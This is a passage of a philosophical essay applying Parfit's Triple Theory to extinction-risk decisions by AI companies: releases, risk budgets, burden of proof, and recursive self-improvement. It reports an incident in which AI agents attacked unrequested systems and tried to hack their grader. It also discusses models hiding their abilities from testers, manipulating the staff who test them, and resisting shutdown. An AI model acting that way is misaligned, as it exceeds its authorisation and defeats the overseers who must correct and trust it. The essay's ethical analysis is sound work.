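- It is optimific, as rule consequentialists require, which means that things would go best if everyone accepted it.
- It is one of the only principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will, as a revised Kantian formula requires.
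- No one could reasonably reject it, as Scanlon requires.

Parfit argued that the same principles meet all three conditions because the Kantian condition leads to the other two.

Parfit defined the "best" outcome as the one that everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view, which need not be the one with the most well-being. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) reports Michael Otsuka's worry that, under this definition, an "optimific" principle could be consequentialist in name only, because someone could claim that, impartially, we should always prefer that nobody kills an innocent person as a means, whatever else happens.

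### How the argument runs

Parfit revises Kant's formula of universal law in two ways. He drops its appeal to maxims, because an egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward has a bad maxim but does nothing wrong. He also asks what *everyone* could rationally will, instead of what the agent could. A man who can save his own life only by murdering someone might rationally will that everyone believe such murders are permissible, but his victim could hardly will the same.

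To apply the new formula, we imagine each person in turn choosing principles for the whole world, knowing who she is and how each principle would burden her. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, an early version of the argument, Parfit (2004) contrasts this knowledge with the ignorance in Rawls's original position. He compares that ignorance to a frontal lobotomy because it suppresses people's disagreements without resolving them.

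The argument from the Kantian formula to rule consequentialism has five premises:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone's strongest impartial reasons favour the optimific principles.
4. Nobody has conflicting reasons that decisively outweigh these impartial ones.
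5. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.

Everyone therefore ought to follow the optimific principles, as rule consequentialists believe. Parfit adds that the only principles everyone could rationally will are very probably those that no one could reasonably reject, which are the principles contractualists say we ought to follow.

Premise 4 is doubtful if a woman or her child would die under the optimific principles. Parfit answers that people aren't rationally required to put themselves first. A man could rationally either accept a painful death to save several strangers or refuse to. The woman is also choosing principles for everybody at all times, so the principle under which her child dies may save millions of others.

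Chappell finds it odd that whether a parent may sacrifice a child to save five people should depend on how many generations come later. For anyone still unconvinced, Parfit suggests asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. But he had earlier compared this device to a lobotomy, and Chappell doubts that anything justifies using it if parents really have decisive reasons to put their children first.

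Parfit also limits the reasons that people may consider. They may not appeal to beliefs about which acts are wrong, because the argument is supposed to establish which acts are wrong. Suppose a rescuer can save one person's life only by destroying another's leg. Most people think this would be wrong, but in choosing a principle they may compare only the losses, and a life is a greater loss than a leg. Otsuka replies that our sense of wrongness may alert us to some further reason against harming people as a means, and that we could then appeal to this reason directly. In the launch case, a person therefore may not object that the launch would violate her rights, but she may still object that she would lose years of life or have no say in whether she lives.

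In the earlier version, Parfit suggested that people could not rationally choose rule-utilitarian principles that would impose great burdens on them. He counted this as an advantage of his formula, because the formula would then protect these people. By 2011 he was arguing that everyone could rationally choose the optimific principles, even those who would bear great burdens under them. Either he had changed his mind or he expected the optimific principles to impose lighter burdens than utilitarian ones.

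### What each tradition gives up

Act consequentialism is not part of the Triple Theory, because its supporters see no reason to obey the best general rule when breaking it would do more good. Parfit still took the view seriously. Chappell points out that Parfit never explicitly rejected the claim that all that ultimately matters is how well things go, which seems to support act consequentialism. In a third volume, Parfit developed a version of act consequentialism in which some acts, such as breaking a promise, are bad in themselves. He still concluded that rule consequentialism was more plausible, according to *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics* (Hooker 2021).

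Parfit's formula drops Kant's appeal to maxims, so it gives the same verdict on a developer who launches a system to save lives and one who launches an identical system for a bonus, although Parfit would say that only the first deserves moral credit. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, think the formula also leaves out a more basic part of Kant's ethics. Kant derives reasons for action from the rational will, whereas Parfit starts with reasons that exist independently of it. McNaughton and Rawling conclude that Parfit's agreement with rule consequentialists is no evidence that a genuine Kantian would also agree with them.

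Contractualists have to give up Scanlon's ban on adding complaints together. In Parfit's example, doctors can give one person 20 more years of life or give a thousand people five more years each. Scanlon compares 20 years with five and favours the one person. Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably reject this, because together they would lose 5,000 years. In version two of the launch case, the ex ante contractualist and the consequentialist differ because of this ban. If all years count alike, dropping it lowers the contractualist's cut-off from 20 per cent to 4.8 per cent, the same as the consequentialist's.

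In Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017), Parfit answered the charge that he had thrown away too much in revising the theories. He wrote that sailors jettison cargo to save the passengers, and that many Kantians had reluctantly decided that Kant's formula could not be made to work. He thought Scanlon had thrown away something that most people rightly believe about the moral importance of how many people are affected. These are good reasons for preferring the revised theories, but they don't show that people who reject the revisions already agree with him. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, notes that members of all three traditions have complained of being misrepresented. Scanlon objected that his own theory is based on agreement between people, while Parfit's is based on good results.

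The philosopher Susan Wolf objected that Parfit's reading of Kant neglects actual consent. Parfit replied that many acts are wrong because people have not agreed to them, even if they could rationally have agreed. He suggested a principle that gives everyone rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. The Triple Theory leaves room for such a right against being exposed to the risks of a launch, but only if general acceptance of the right would make things go best.

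### Two principles for dangerous technology

Parfit does not say in detail which principles pass his test. Two candidates for world-scale risks are:

- The benefit principle, which lets people impose a risk whenever its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.
- The authorisation principle, which lets people impose a world-scale risk only with collective authorisation.

If everyone applied the benefit principle perfectly, no other rule could produce better results. But under Brad Hooker's standard definition of rule consequentialism, which McNaughton and Rawling quote, the right code is the one with the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority internalise it. This value takes into account the results of people's mistakes and the burden of teaching them the code.

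Suppose five developers could each launch the same system, which has the same benefits as version one. The risk that it kills everyone is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 60 per cent. A launch adds 18.8 years to the average person's life expectancy if the risk is 2 per cent, and takes away 16 if it is 60 per cent. Under the benefit principle, each developer decides for herself, and if any of them launches, everyone bears the result. Under the authorisation principle, a single public body decides. The error rates in the table are invented.

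| Who decides | Good launch goes ahead | Bad launch goes ahead | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who each err one time in ten | Almost always | 41% | 6.1 years |
| Developers whose self-interest makes them approve bad launches three times in ten | Almost always | 83% | 2.7 years |
| A public body that errs one time in ten | 90% | 10% | 7.7 years |
| A timid body that also blocks half of all good launches | 50% | 10% | 3.9 years |

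The authorisation principle is optimific if the public body is competent. If the body is timid, whether the principle is optimific depends on how biased the developers are. Honest developers would do better than a body that blocked more than about a quarter of good launches, but self-interested developers would do worse than even a body that blocked half of them. If 100 billion future people were counted, even the 2 per cent launch would be a loss, and the better principle would be whichever stopped more launches.

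The authorisation principle also needs an exception for emergencies, such as an asteroid that will arrive before anyone can hold a vote. McNaughton and Rawling say that the most plausible versions of rule consequentialism let people break a rule when following it would lead to disaster. If developers could decide for themselves when disaster threatened, any of them could cite a reckless rival as the threat, and the authorisation principle would in practice become the benefit principle. The exception is much safer when outsiders can confirm the danger, as astronomers could with the asteroid.

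Suppose a woman in version two has 40 years left and is certain to gain nothing. At a 2 per cent risk, the launch reduces her life expectancy by 0.8 years and gives humanity a net gain of about 9 billion years. If the benefit principle is optimific, Parfit must say that she could rationally will it. That seems right, because giving up about ten months for so large a gain is no odder than dying for a few strangers. She could also rationally will the authorisation principle, which protects her.

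A dying patient whom the launch might save is in the opposite position. If the benefit principle is optimific, the authorisation principle is worse both for him and impartially, so he has no sufficient reason to choose it. Likewise, if the authorisation principle is optimific, the woman has no sufficient reason to choose the benefit principle, which is worse both for her and impartially. In each case the optimific principle is the only one that everyone has sufficient reason to choose, as premise 5 requires.

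The woman can therefore veto only principles that are already worse for the world. A contractualist might reply that a person can reasonably refuse a sacrifice that she could also rationally make, as most people would say of someone who declines to die for strangers. If this is also true of the woman, she might reasonably reject the benefit principle even if everyone could rationally will it. Parfit can rule this out only by showing that somebody, perhaps the dying patient, has a stronger objection to every alternative, and contractualists disagree about whether anyone does.

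### Accepting a principle and following it

Parfit asks what would happen if *everyone* accepted a principle. The philosopher Michael Ridge objects that a plausible rule consequentialism must take account of every level of acceptance. Suppose one code tells developers never to launch and tells governments to save money by keeping no means of stopping them. The code would work well and cost little if everyone accepted it, but if one developer in twenty rejected it, nobody could stop those developers from launching. Ridge would judge a code by its average results across all levels of acceptance, which would favour a code that includes inspections and enforcement.

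Ridge thinks this undermines Parfit's argument, though he believes one could make a different case for convergence. Giving equal weight to every level of acceptance seems arbitrary, since a regulator needs to know how a rule will work at the levels she can realistically expect. But Ridge's main point is correct, because rules for dangerous technology matter most when somebody is likely to break them.

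Even if everyone accepts a principle, they may not act on it. Nebel (2012), in *A Counterexample to Parfit's Rule Consequentialism*, imagines an Indifference World, where people's moral beliefs never move them to act. Accepting any principle there has the same results as accepting any other, so either no principle is optimific or all of them are. If none is, murder and torture are permissible. If all are, people ought both to torture one another and not to.

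In correspondence with Nebel, Parfit replied that we should look for principles whose acceptance would be best across all possible worlds, so we can ignore a world in which acceptance makes no difference. Nebel sees no reason why results in merely possible worlds should determine what we ought to do in ours. Parfit also suggested that accepting a principle could mean deciding to try to follow it. Nebel objects that such principles closely resemble the maxims Parfit had removed from Kant's formula. He also imagines a Mistakes World, where people who try to follow a principle always break it. The best principle for them to accept would be one requiring torture, because they would then fail to torture anyone, but it would be absurd to say that they ought to torture people.

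Real developers could easily face a milder form of this problem. If they all underestimated risks tenfold, the best limit to teach them in version two would be about 0.48 per cent instead of 4.8 per cent. A developer who had correctly measured her risk at 2 per cent would then act wrongly by launching, even if the launch would do more good than harm. Portmore (2017) argues in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism* that rule consequentialism sometimes requires acts that we lack sufficient reason to do. If he is right, Parfit must either give up rule consequentialism, and the Triple Theory with it, or admit that morality matters less than he thought.

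Parfit could answer that the wrongness of breaking the rule gives the developer a further reason to obey it. McNaughton and Rawling object that this counts the same reasons twice. The danger to the public counts once when people choose the rule, and again as part of the wrongness of breaking it.

Nebel suggests judging principles by what would happen if people actually followed them. This deals with his two imaginary worlds, but it reverses the result for dangerous technology. Developers who followed the benefit principle perfectly would correct for their own bias and for the unilateralist's curse, so no errors would be left to count against it. Nebel acknowledges that such a theory is closer to act consequentialism. Rule consequentialists who judge by acceptance and those who judge by compliance could therefore disagree about whether a developer needs anyone's authorisation.

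### Three theories or one

Even if Parfit's argument succeeded, it would be unclear what he had shown. Baumann describes two possibilities and thinks both defeat Parfit's purpose. One is that there are still three theories, which give the same verdicts for different reasons. A consequentialist says that an unauthorised launch is wrong because a rule against it has the best results, and a Kantian says it is wrong because not everyone could will a principle that permits it. Baumann compares the three theories to scientific theories that predict the same observations but make incompatible claims about what nobody can observe. If no evidence favours one of the moral theories over the others, then by Parfit's own standard for disagreement we should not believe any of them.

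The other possibility is that only the Triple Theory is left. Parfit called it "only one-third Consequentialist". Baumann replies that it isn't consequentialist at all, because it does not explain the wrongness of acts by their results. Most moral theorists would then have been wrong about what makes acts wrong. Baumann considers whether each tradition might supply part of a single explanation, but doubts that Parfit meant this or that it could work. Kantians normally claim to have the whole explanation, even when consequentialists reach the same verdict.

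The theories' different reasons matter to a regulator because they can lead to different verdicts when circumstances change. McNaughton and Rawling point out that the best rules depend partly on how hard they are to teach. In a society so fond of blood sports that stamping them out would take unreasonable effort, the best code might allow them. Similarly, if developers were so eager to launch that training them to wait would do more harm than good, the best code might not require authorisation. Kantians who think that an unauthorised launch shows contempt for the people it endangers would still object to it, however hard developers were to train.

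### What agreement would prove

Parfit took convergence as an encouraging sign that he was on the right track. How encouraging it is depends on how the theories came to agree. Suppose each of three theories has a 70 per cent chance of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If nothing else favours either answer and all three agree, the probability that they are right is

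0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93 per cent.

If someone has revised two of the theories until they match the third, their agreement adds no evidence, so the probability is still 70 per cent. McNaughton and Rawling make this objection without the arithmetic, arguing that the further Parfit moves from the usual versions of the theories, the less their agreement can prove.

Parfit gave a separate argument for each change to the theories, rather than revising them merely to make them match. If those arguments are sound, the revised theories are more likely to be true, but the evidence for this is the arguments themselves, and the agreement adds little. For example, the case for letting the thousand patients add up their lost years is just as good whether or not it brings contractualists closer to consequentialists.

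Hooker, a rule consequentialist, attributes the convergence to reflective equilibrium, a method moral philosophers commonly use in which they adjust their general principles and their intuitions about cases until the two fit together. If supporters of every theory keep adjusting it to fit much the same intuitions, the best versions will have similar implications. He suggests that common-sense morality also belongs in the group, which would make a Quadruple Theory, and that a good theory of virtue might make it a Quintuple one.

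Chappell doubts that agreement would settle much, because someone could always hold a coherent opposing view, and whether anybody actually holds it makes no difference to whether it is true. But Chappell accepts that other people's disagreement can alert us to mistakes in our own reasoning. If it can, this argument goes too far, because agreement between people who reasoned separately is then some evidence that they have not made a mistake. The three traditions all condemn a developer who skips a month of useful safety work to protect her revenue, and their agreement is evidence of this kind because it doesn't depend on Parfit's revisions.

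Parfit was more cautious than his image of the mountain suggests. In *Reading Parfit* he wrote that we have strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory, but that he had not claimed we ought to, and that we could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with our intuitions. That test works better for murder and promise-breaking than for the launch. Nearly everyone has firm intuitions about murder, so a theory that permits it too easily has to change, but few people have firm intuitions about whether a 2 per cent chance of extinction is worth 20 more years of life. Philosophers could therefore adjust their theories to fit everything they feel sure of and still set very different limits on p.

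## What the three traditions say to the companies building advanced AI

Executives at the leading AI companies have described both the danger and the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also warned that companies could lose control of their systems, that criminals could use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that AI could badly disrupt the economy. He thought the danger had grown since the summer because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

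Amodei's other reason for alarm was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

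OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and says that OpenAI will hold back from building larger models when it needs to, but cannot deal with the danger alone. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers.

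In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The size of the risk depends on how companies train and test their models and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. This is a fair correction to the launch case, which treats p as fixed. But a company that can lower p is also responsible for any risk it could have removed and didn't.

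### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström compares Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with a taxi driver who would jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing all four people in the car. In August 2025 Altman was deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Häggström notes that nobody knew the odds of catastrophe from GPT-5, that 8 billion lives were at stake instead of four, and that Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he might endanger. He thinks each difference gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

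If everyone in the taxi has 40 years left, a 1 per cent risk of death shortens each person's life expectancy by 146 days. Saving five minutes would be worth it only if the risk were below about one in four million. The driver acts wrongly on almost any moral theory, so the case does not help to choose between them. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than a shorter taxi ride, but holds that the possible harm still exceeds the intended benefit by many orders of magnitude. Someone who expects AI to add decades to everyone's life would deny that, but no single release adds those decades. If releasing a model brings future cures forward by a month, its medical benefit is one month's earlier access to them. A company that weighs the risk of one release against the benefits of the whole technology makes the release look much better than it is.

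The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2 per cent, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. By that reasoning, the right figure depends on how far AI would reduce the other dangers. If those dangers posed a total risk of only 1 per cent, removing them could not make up for a 2 per cent risk from AI. Häggström says only that his own figure is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well above 10 per cent.

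A Faust parameter describes a gamble that someone would accept, but her willingness to take it does not entitle her to make the same gamble for a neighbour who would accept a risk of at most one in a million.

Häggström also warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new model from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

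1 − 0.98^n,

which is 49.7 per cent after 34 releases and 50.7 per cent after 35. To keep the total for 35 releases down to 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700. The companies would also have to share the limit. If five companies each kept their own total to 2 per cent, the world would face a risk of 9.6 per cent.

The risks may not be independent. If all 35 models had the same fatal flaw or none of them did, releases after the first would add no risk, and the total would stay at 2 per cent. But the risk could also grow as models become more capable. If it started at 0.01 per cent and doubled with each release, the eighth release would carry a risk of 1.28 per cent. That would pass a 2 per cent test applied to single releases, although the eight together would carry a risk of about 2.5 per cent.

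### Who has to prove what

Häggström argues that before developers deploy a system, they should have to show convincingly that the risk is small. When the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge, this rule would stop a release that would go ahead if critics bore the burden of proof.

All three traditions give reasons to put the burden on the developer, who chooses to create an irreversible danger and knows far more about it than the people exposed to it.

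It is much harder to say what would count as proof. An engineer can be 95 per cent confident that a machine fails less than 2 per cent of the time if it runs about 150 times without a failure. Nobody can test for extinction that way. A good record does not help much either, because even if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, there would be a 49 per cent chance that 35 releases caused no harm. A developer therefore has to argue from an understanding of how the system works.

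Häggström thinks the tests that companies were running in 2025 could not support such an argument, for three reasons:

- No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet once millions of people use it.
- A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, so the results are trustworthy only if the model is already known to be honest.
- Staff have to use a model in order to test it, and a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate them.

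In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI listed models hiding abilities from testers among the problems it hoped to develop tests for later. Häggström reads this as close to an admission that the existing tests did not work. He also quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and called for more research. He compares this with the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. The comparison works here because OpenAI published its doubts when it released the model, not a year afterwards.

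Companies have since promised outsiders more access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who come from an independent organisation and have much the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Government supervisors sometimes work on site at banks in a similar way. By November evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and Amodei says a White House agreement with the industry recommended similar steps for other companies.

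Evaluators who watch the training can notice trouble before the company's staff start relying on a model, which partly answers Häggström's third complaint. They still cannot test every situation, and a model that deceives the company may deceive them too. As Amodei describes their role, they verify and report but cannot stop a release. Gabriel Weil objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. He would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. That would work for a cyberattack or a chemical accident, but an insurer has no financial reason to worry about extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

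### Utilitarians inside the companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. The AI researcher David Krueger had earlier told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, and that many have said so publicly, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

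The launch case shows how utilitarian reasoning could lead there. Suppose 10^16 people will live if humanity survives, and a utilitarian cares equally about the well-being of humans and AIs. In version one, her cut-off for p depends on how good the future would be if AIs killed all humans and carried on.

| Value of the AIs' future compared with humanity's | Launch if p is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 5 million |
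| Half | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 99% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Equal | 33% |
| 101% | Any risk is acceptable |

In the last row, launching has a higher expected value than not launching, even though it is certain to kill everyone alive. Contractualists and Kantians would never endorse the launch on that basis, because the AIs' happiness could not justify the killing to the people killed.

Hendrycks's article, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, drew several replies on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One reader pointed out that an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, which need not include anybody's well-being, its own included. Utilitarians who want happy AIs therefore also need to work out how to control AIs' goals. Another reader wrote that utilitarians can favour human survival and human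 control because AIs may have no well-being, or may suffer.

These replies are strong, but they don't cover everyone. A utilitarian who thinks the AIs' future would probably be worthless belongs near the top of the table and is far more cautious than most other people. But someone who sees a 2 per cent chance that the AIs' future would be 50 times as valuable as ours has to treat the two futures as equal in expectation, and her cut-off rises to 33 per cent. Hendrycks is right that this style of reasoning is dangerous when used by someone who can launch on her own authority, since a small change in a very speculative guess changes her answer completely.

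The same readers complained that Hendrycks considers impartiality false because he dislikes its conclusions. One remarked that slave owners would have disliked them too. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that Hendrycks' own theory, Eigenism, implies that making more copies of a suffering person is hardly bad at all if enough copies already exist. Even if this objection is correct, it does not make utilitarians at AI companies any safer.

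Amodei's public case for building AI rests on human benefits, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty, and on his belief that careful companies can make the risks very small. Someone could accept this case without sharing Hendrycks's fears or hoping for blissful AIs. Krueger's testimony is evidence that some people in the industry would welcome AIs replacing us, but we would need evidence about release decisions to show that these people influence them.

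Even people who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed would mostly condemn a reckless launch of advanced AI. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, an event, from being extinct, the state that follows. Philosophers disagree about whether being extinct is bad, but nearly all of them, including most who would prefer it, agree that going extinct would be terrible if it killed people against their will.

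### The case for going ahead

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine as he expects, delay will mean that many more families lose someone this way. Anthropic has postponed work on its next model by at least six weeks, and about 7 million people die in six weeks. The delay could lead to that many deaths only if AI will eventually prevent every death and one company's delay postpones this everywhere by the full six weeks. The real number is surely much smaller, but it could still be many thousands.

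Faster growth would also lift many people out of poverty. For people who already live comfortably, though, Jones's model suggests that faster growth justifies much less risk than longer life does. Amodei adds that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian states may build it first. He considers stopping altogether both impossible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

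Others doubt that the danger is so great. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the technology. If so, catastrophe is less likely, but haste also achieves less. A model that designs a drug six weeks sooner saves few lives if trials and hospitals take ten years to get it to patients.

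Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story imposed by the industry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Alexander's argument is stronger. Even if a company exaggerated a danger for profit, the danger could still be real.

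### Releasing a somewhat stronger model

In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Suppose another company has a model somewhat stronger than any on the market and must decide whether to release it now or in six weeks.

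A consequentialist needs to know how much risk the release adds and how much good releasing six weeks earlier would do. On the most generous assumptions, releasing now saves 7 million lives. With 8 billion lives at stake, that would justify adding a risk of extinction of up to about one in 1,100. If AI will prevent only a tenth of deaths, the limit falls to one in 11,000, and also counting 100 billion future people lowers it to about one in 150,000. She should also ask whether six more weeks of testing would reveal anything, because if not, waiting only delays the benefits.

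Several safeguards would largely satisfy her. Outsiders would estimate the risk, since the company's own estimate is likely to be too optimistic. All developers would share a limit on the total risk, so that no company could use the whole limit for each new model. The company would start with a small group of users and keep the model on its own computers so that it could withdraw it, since it could not recall copies that people had downloaded.

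A Kantian wants to know what a company would do if safety and revenue conflicted. What the company gives up is better evidence of this than what it publishes. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its model and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, which is some evidence of good faith. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead of its competitors, when slowing everyone down would hurt it least. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei himself listed AI companies among the main dangers of AI.

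It would help if the company wrote down in advance which test results would stop the release, so that it couldn't change its standard after seeing them. It would also help if the company let its evaluators publish what they found, so that the public wouldn't have to rely on the company's word. The Kantian would also insist that the company tell people what it doesn't know. If the release offers only revenue and convenience, she can accept only a risk about as small as the risks of driving, and the company would have to explain why its risk is that small.

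A contractualist starts with the people who could be harmed. Many of the more likely harms fall well short of extinction. For example, criminals might use a company's AI model to shut down the computers of a hospital whose patients may never have used AI. The company can answer the patients' complaints in part by taking proper care and buying enough insurance to compensate anyone injured. No payment makes up for a death, so the hospital would also need protection from such attacks.

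Suppose a release adds one in 100,000 to the probability of extinction. Someone with 40 years left then loses about three and a half hours of life expectancy. Even if a contractualist multiplies that loss by 25 because the company is creating the danger, it comes to less than four days. A patient whose treatment depends on the release has a much stronger complaint against delay. If nobody's treatment depends on it, the strongest complaint against delay may come from a user who has to spend six weeks with an older model, and the two complaints are close in strength. The contractualist would probably allow the release if the same principle limited how much risk all the other companies could add.

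### Starting research that improves itself

The harder decision is whether to let AI systems design and train their successors without close human direction. Each new system could then help build the next, perhaps much faster than people could check the results. Amodei says companies must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes companies working towards it while warning of its dangers.

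Testing helps even less here than with an ordinary release, because the tested system is only the first in a series. If every step carries some risk, the total risk depends on the number of steps. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026). The table uses invented risks per generation to show the total risk over a year if each new generation begins as soon as the previous wait ends.

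| Wait between generations | Generations in a year | Total risk at 0.1% each | Total risk at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 5.1% | 41% |
| 14 days | 26 | 2.6% | 23% |
| 60 days | 6 | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| 90 days | 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% |

A longer wait also gives people time to find faults, which should lower the risk of each step. But if companies respond by making each generation a larger advance, that risk could rise. A wait protects people only if somebody uses the time to check the new system and can stop it.

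A consequentialist would compare building advanced AI with doing the same research under close human direction, which would deliver many of the same cures somewhat later. She needs to know how much later the cures would come and how much safer the research would be. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk from starting now were 10 per cent, then under Bostrom's timing rule she should wait as long as research removed about a fifth of that risk each year, even if success meant 1,400 years of life for everyone. She would also accept a company starting in order to prevent a worse start by a rival, but only if that argument's strict conditions were met.

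To satisfy her, the company would need a limit on the risk of the whole series, rather than of each generation. People would have to approve every new generation and be able to shut the process down even if the AI tried to prevent it. Outsiders would need to test whether the shutdown works. Without these safeguards she cannot put a credible upper limit on p, and the company could do closely directed research instead.

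A Kantian would ask why the company needs to give up close direction. If directed research can produce the cures, the gain from removing people is speed, and often the profit that comes with it. A company that starts a process it can't follow and hopes it goes well is acting on a maxim that nobody could will for everyone able to do the same. It also gives up its ability to treat people as ends, because it will no longer know what the process is about to do to them. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Torres discusses, went further. He thought humans are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for their actions, and that we must never act in a way that could prevent such beings from existing in the future.

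A follower of Jonas would not accept any real chance of extinction in exchange for faster progress. Other Kantians could allow the research to prevent a greater danger, if outsiders had confirmed the danger and if closely directed research could not do so in time. They would still want people to understand and approve each step, which is almost the close direction that the company wanted to remove.

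The contractualist's verdict again depends on how she compares complaints. If directed research takes a year longer and she compares complaints one at a time, by years of life, someone who would die within that year may have the strongest complaint, as with the launch. But the billions of people who would bear the risk have the stronger case if she allows smaller complaints to be added together, or if she gives enough weight to people's interest in having some control over whether they live.

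On that stricter view, the company would need permission to begin from a public body that answers to more people than the company's customers and shareholders. Amodei partly agrees. He has argued that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and one of his proposals for legislation is a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A voluntary 14-day wait does not meet the contractualist's demand, because the company that imposes it can also shorten it. A legal wait would come closer if inspectors could enforce it and a public body could extend it when the inspectors found something wrong.
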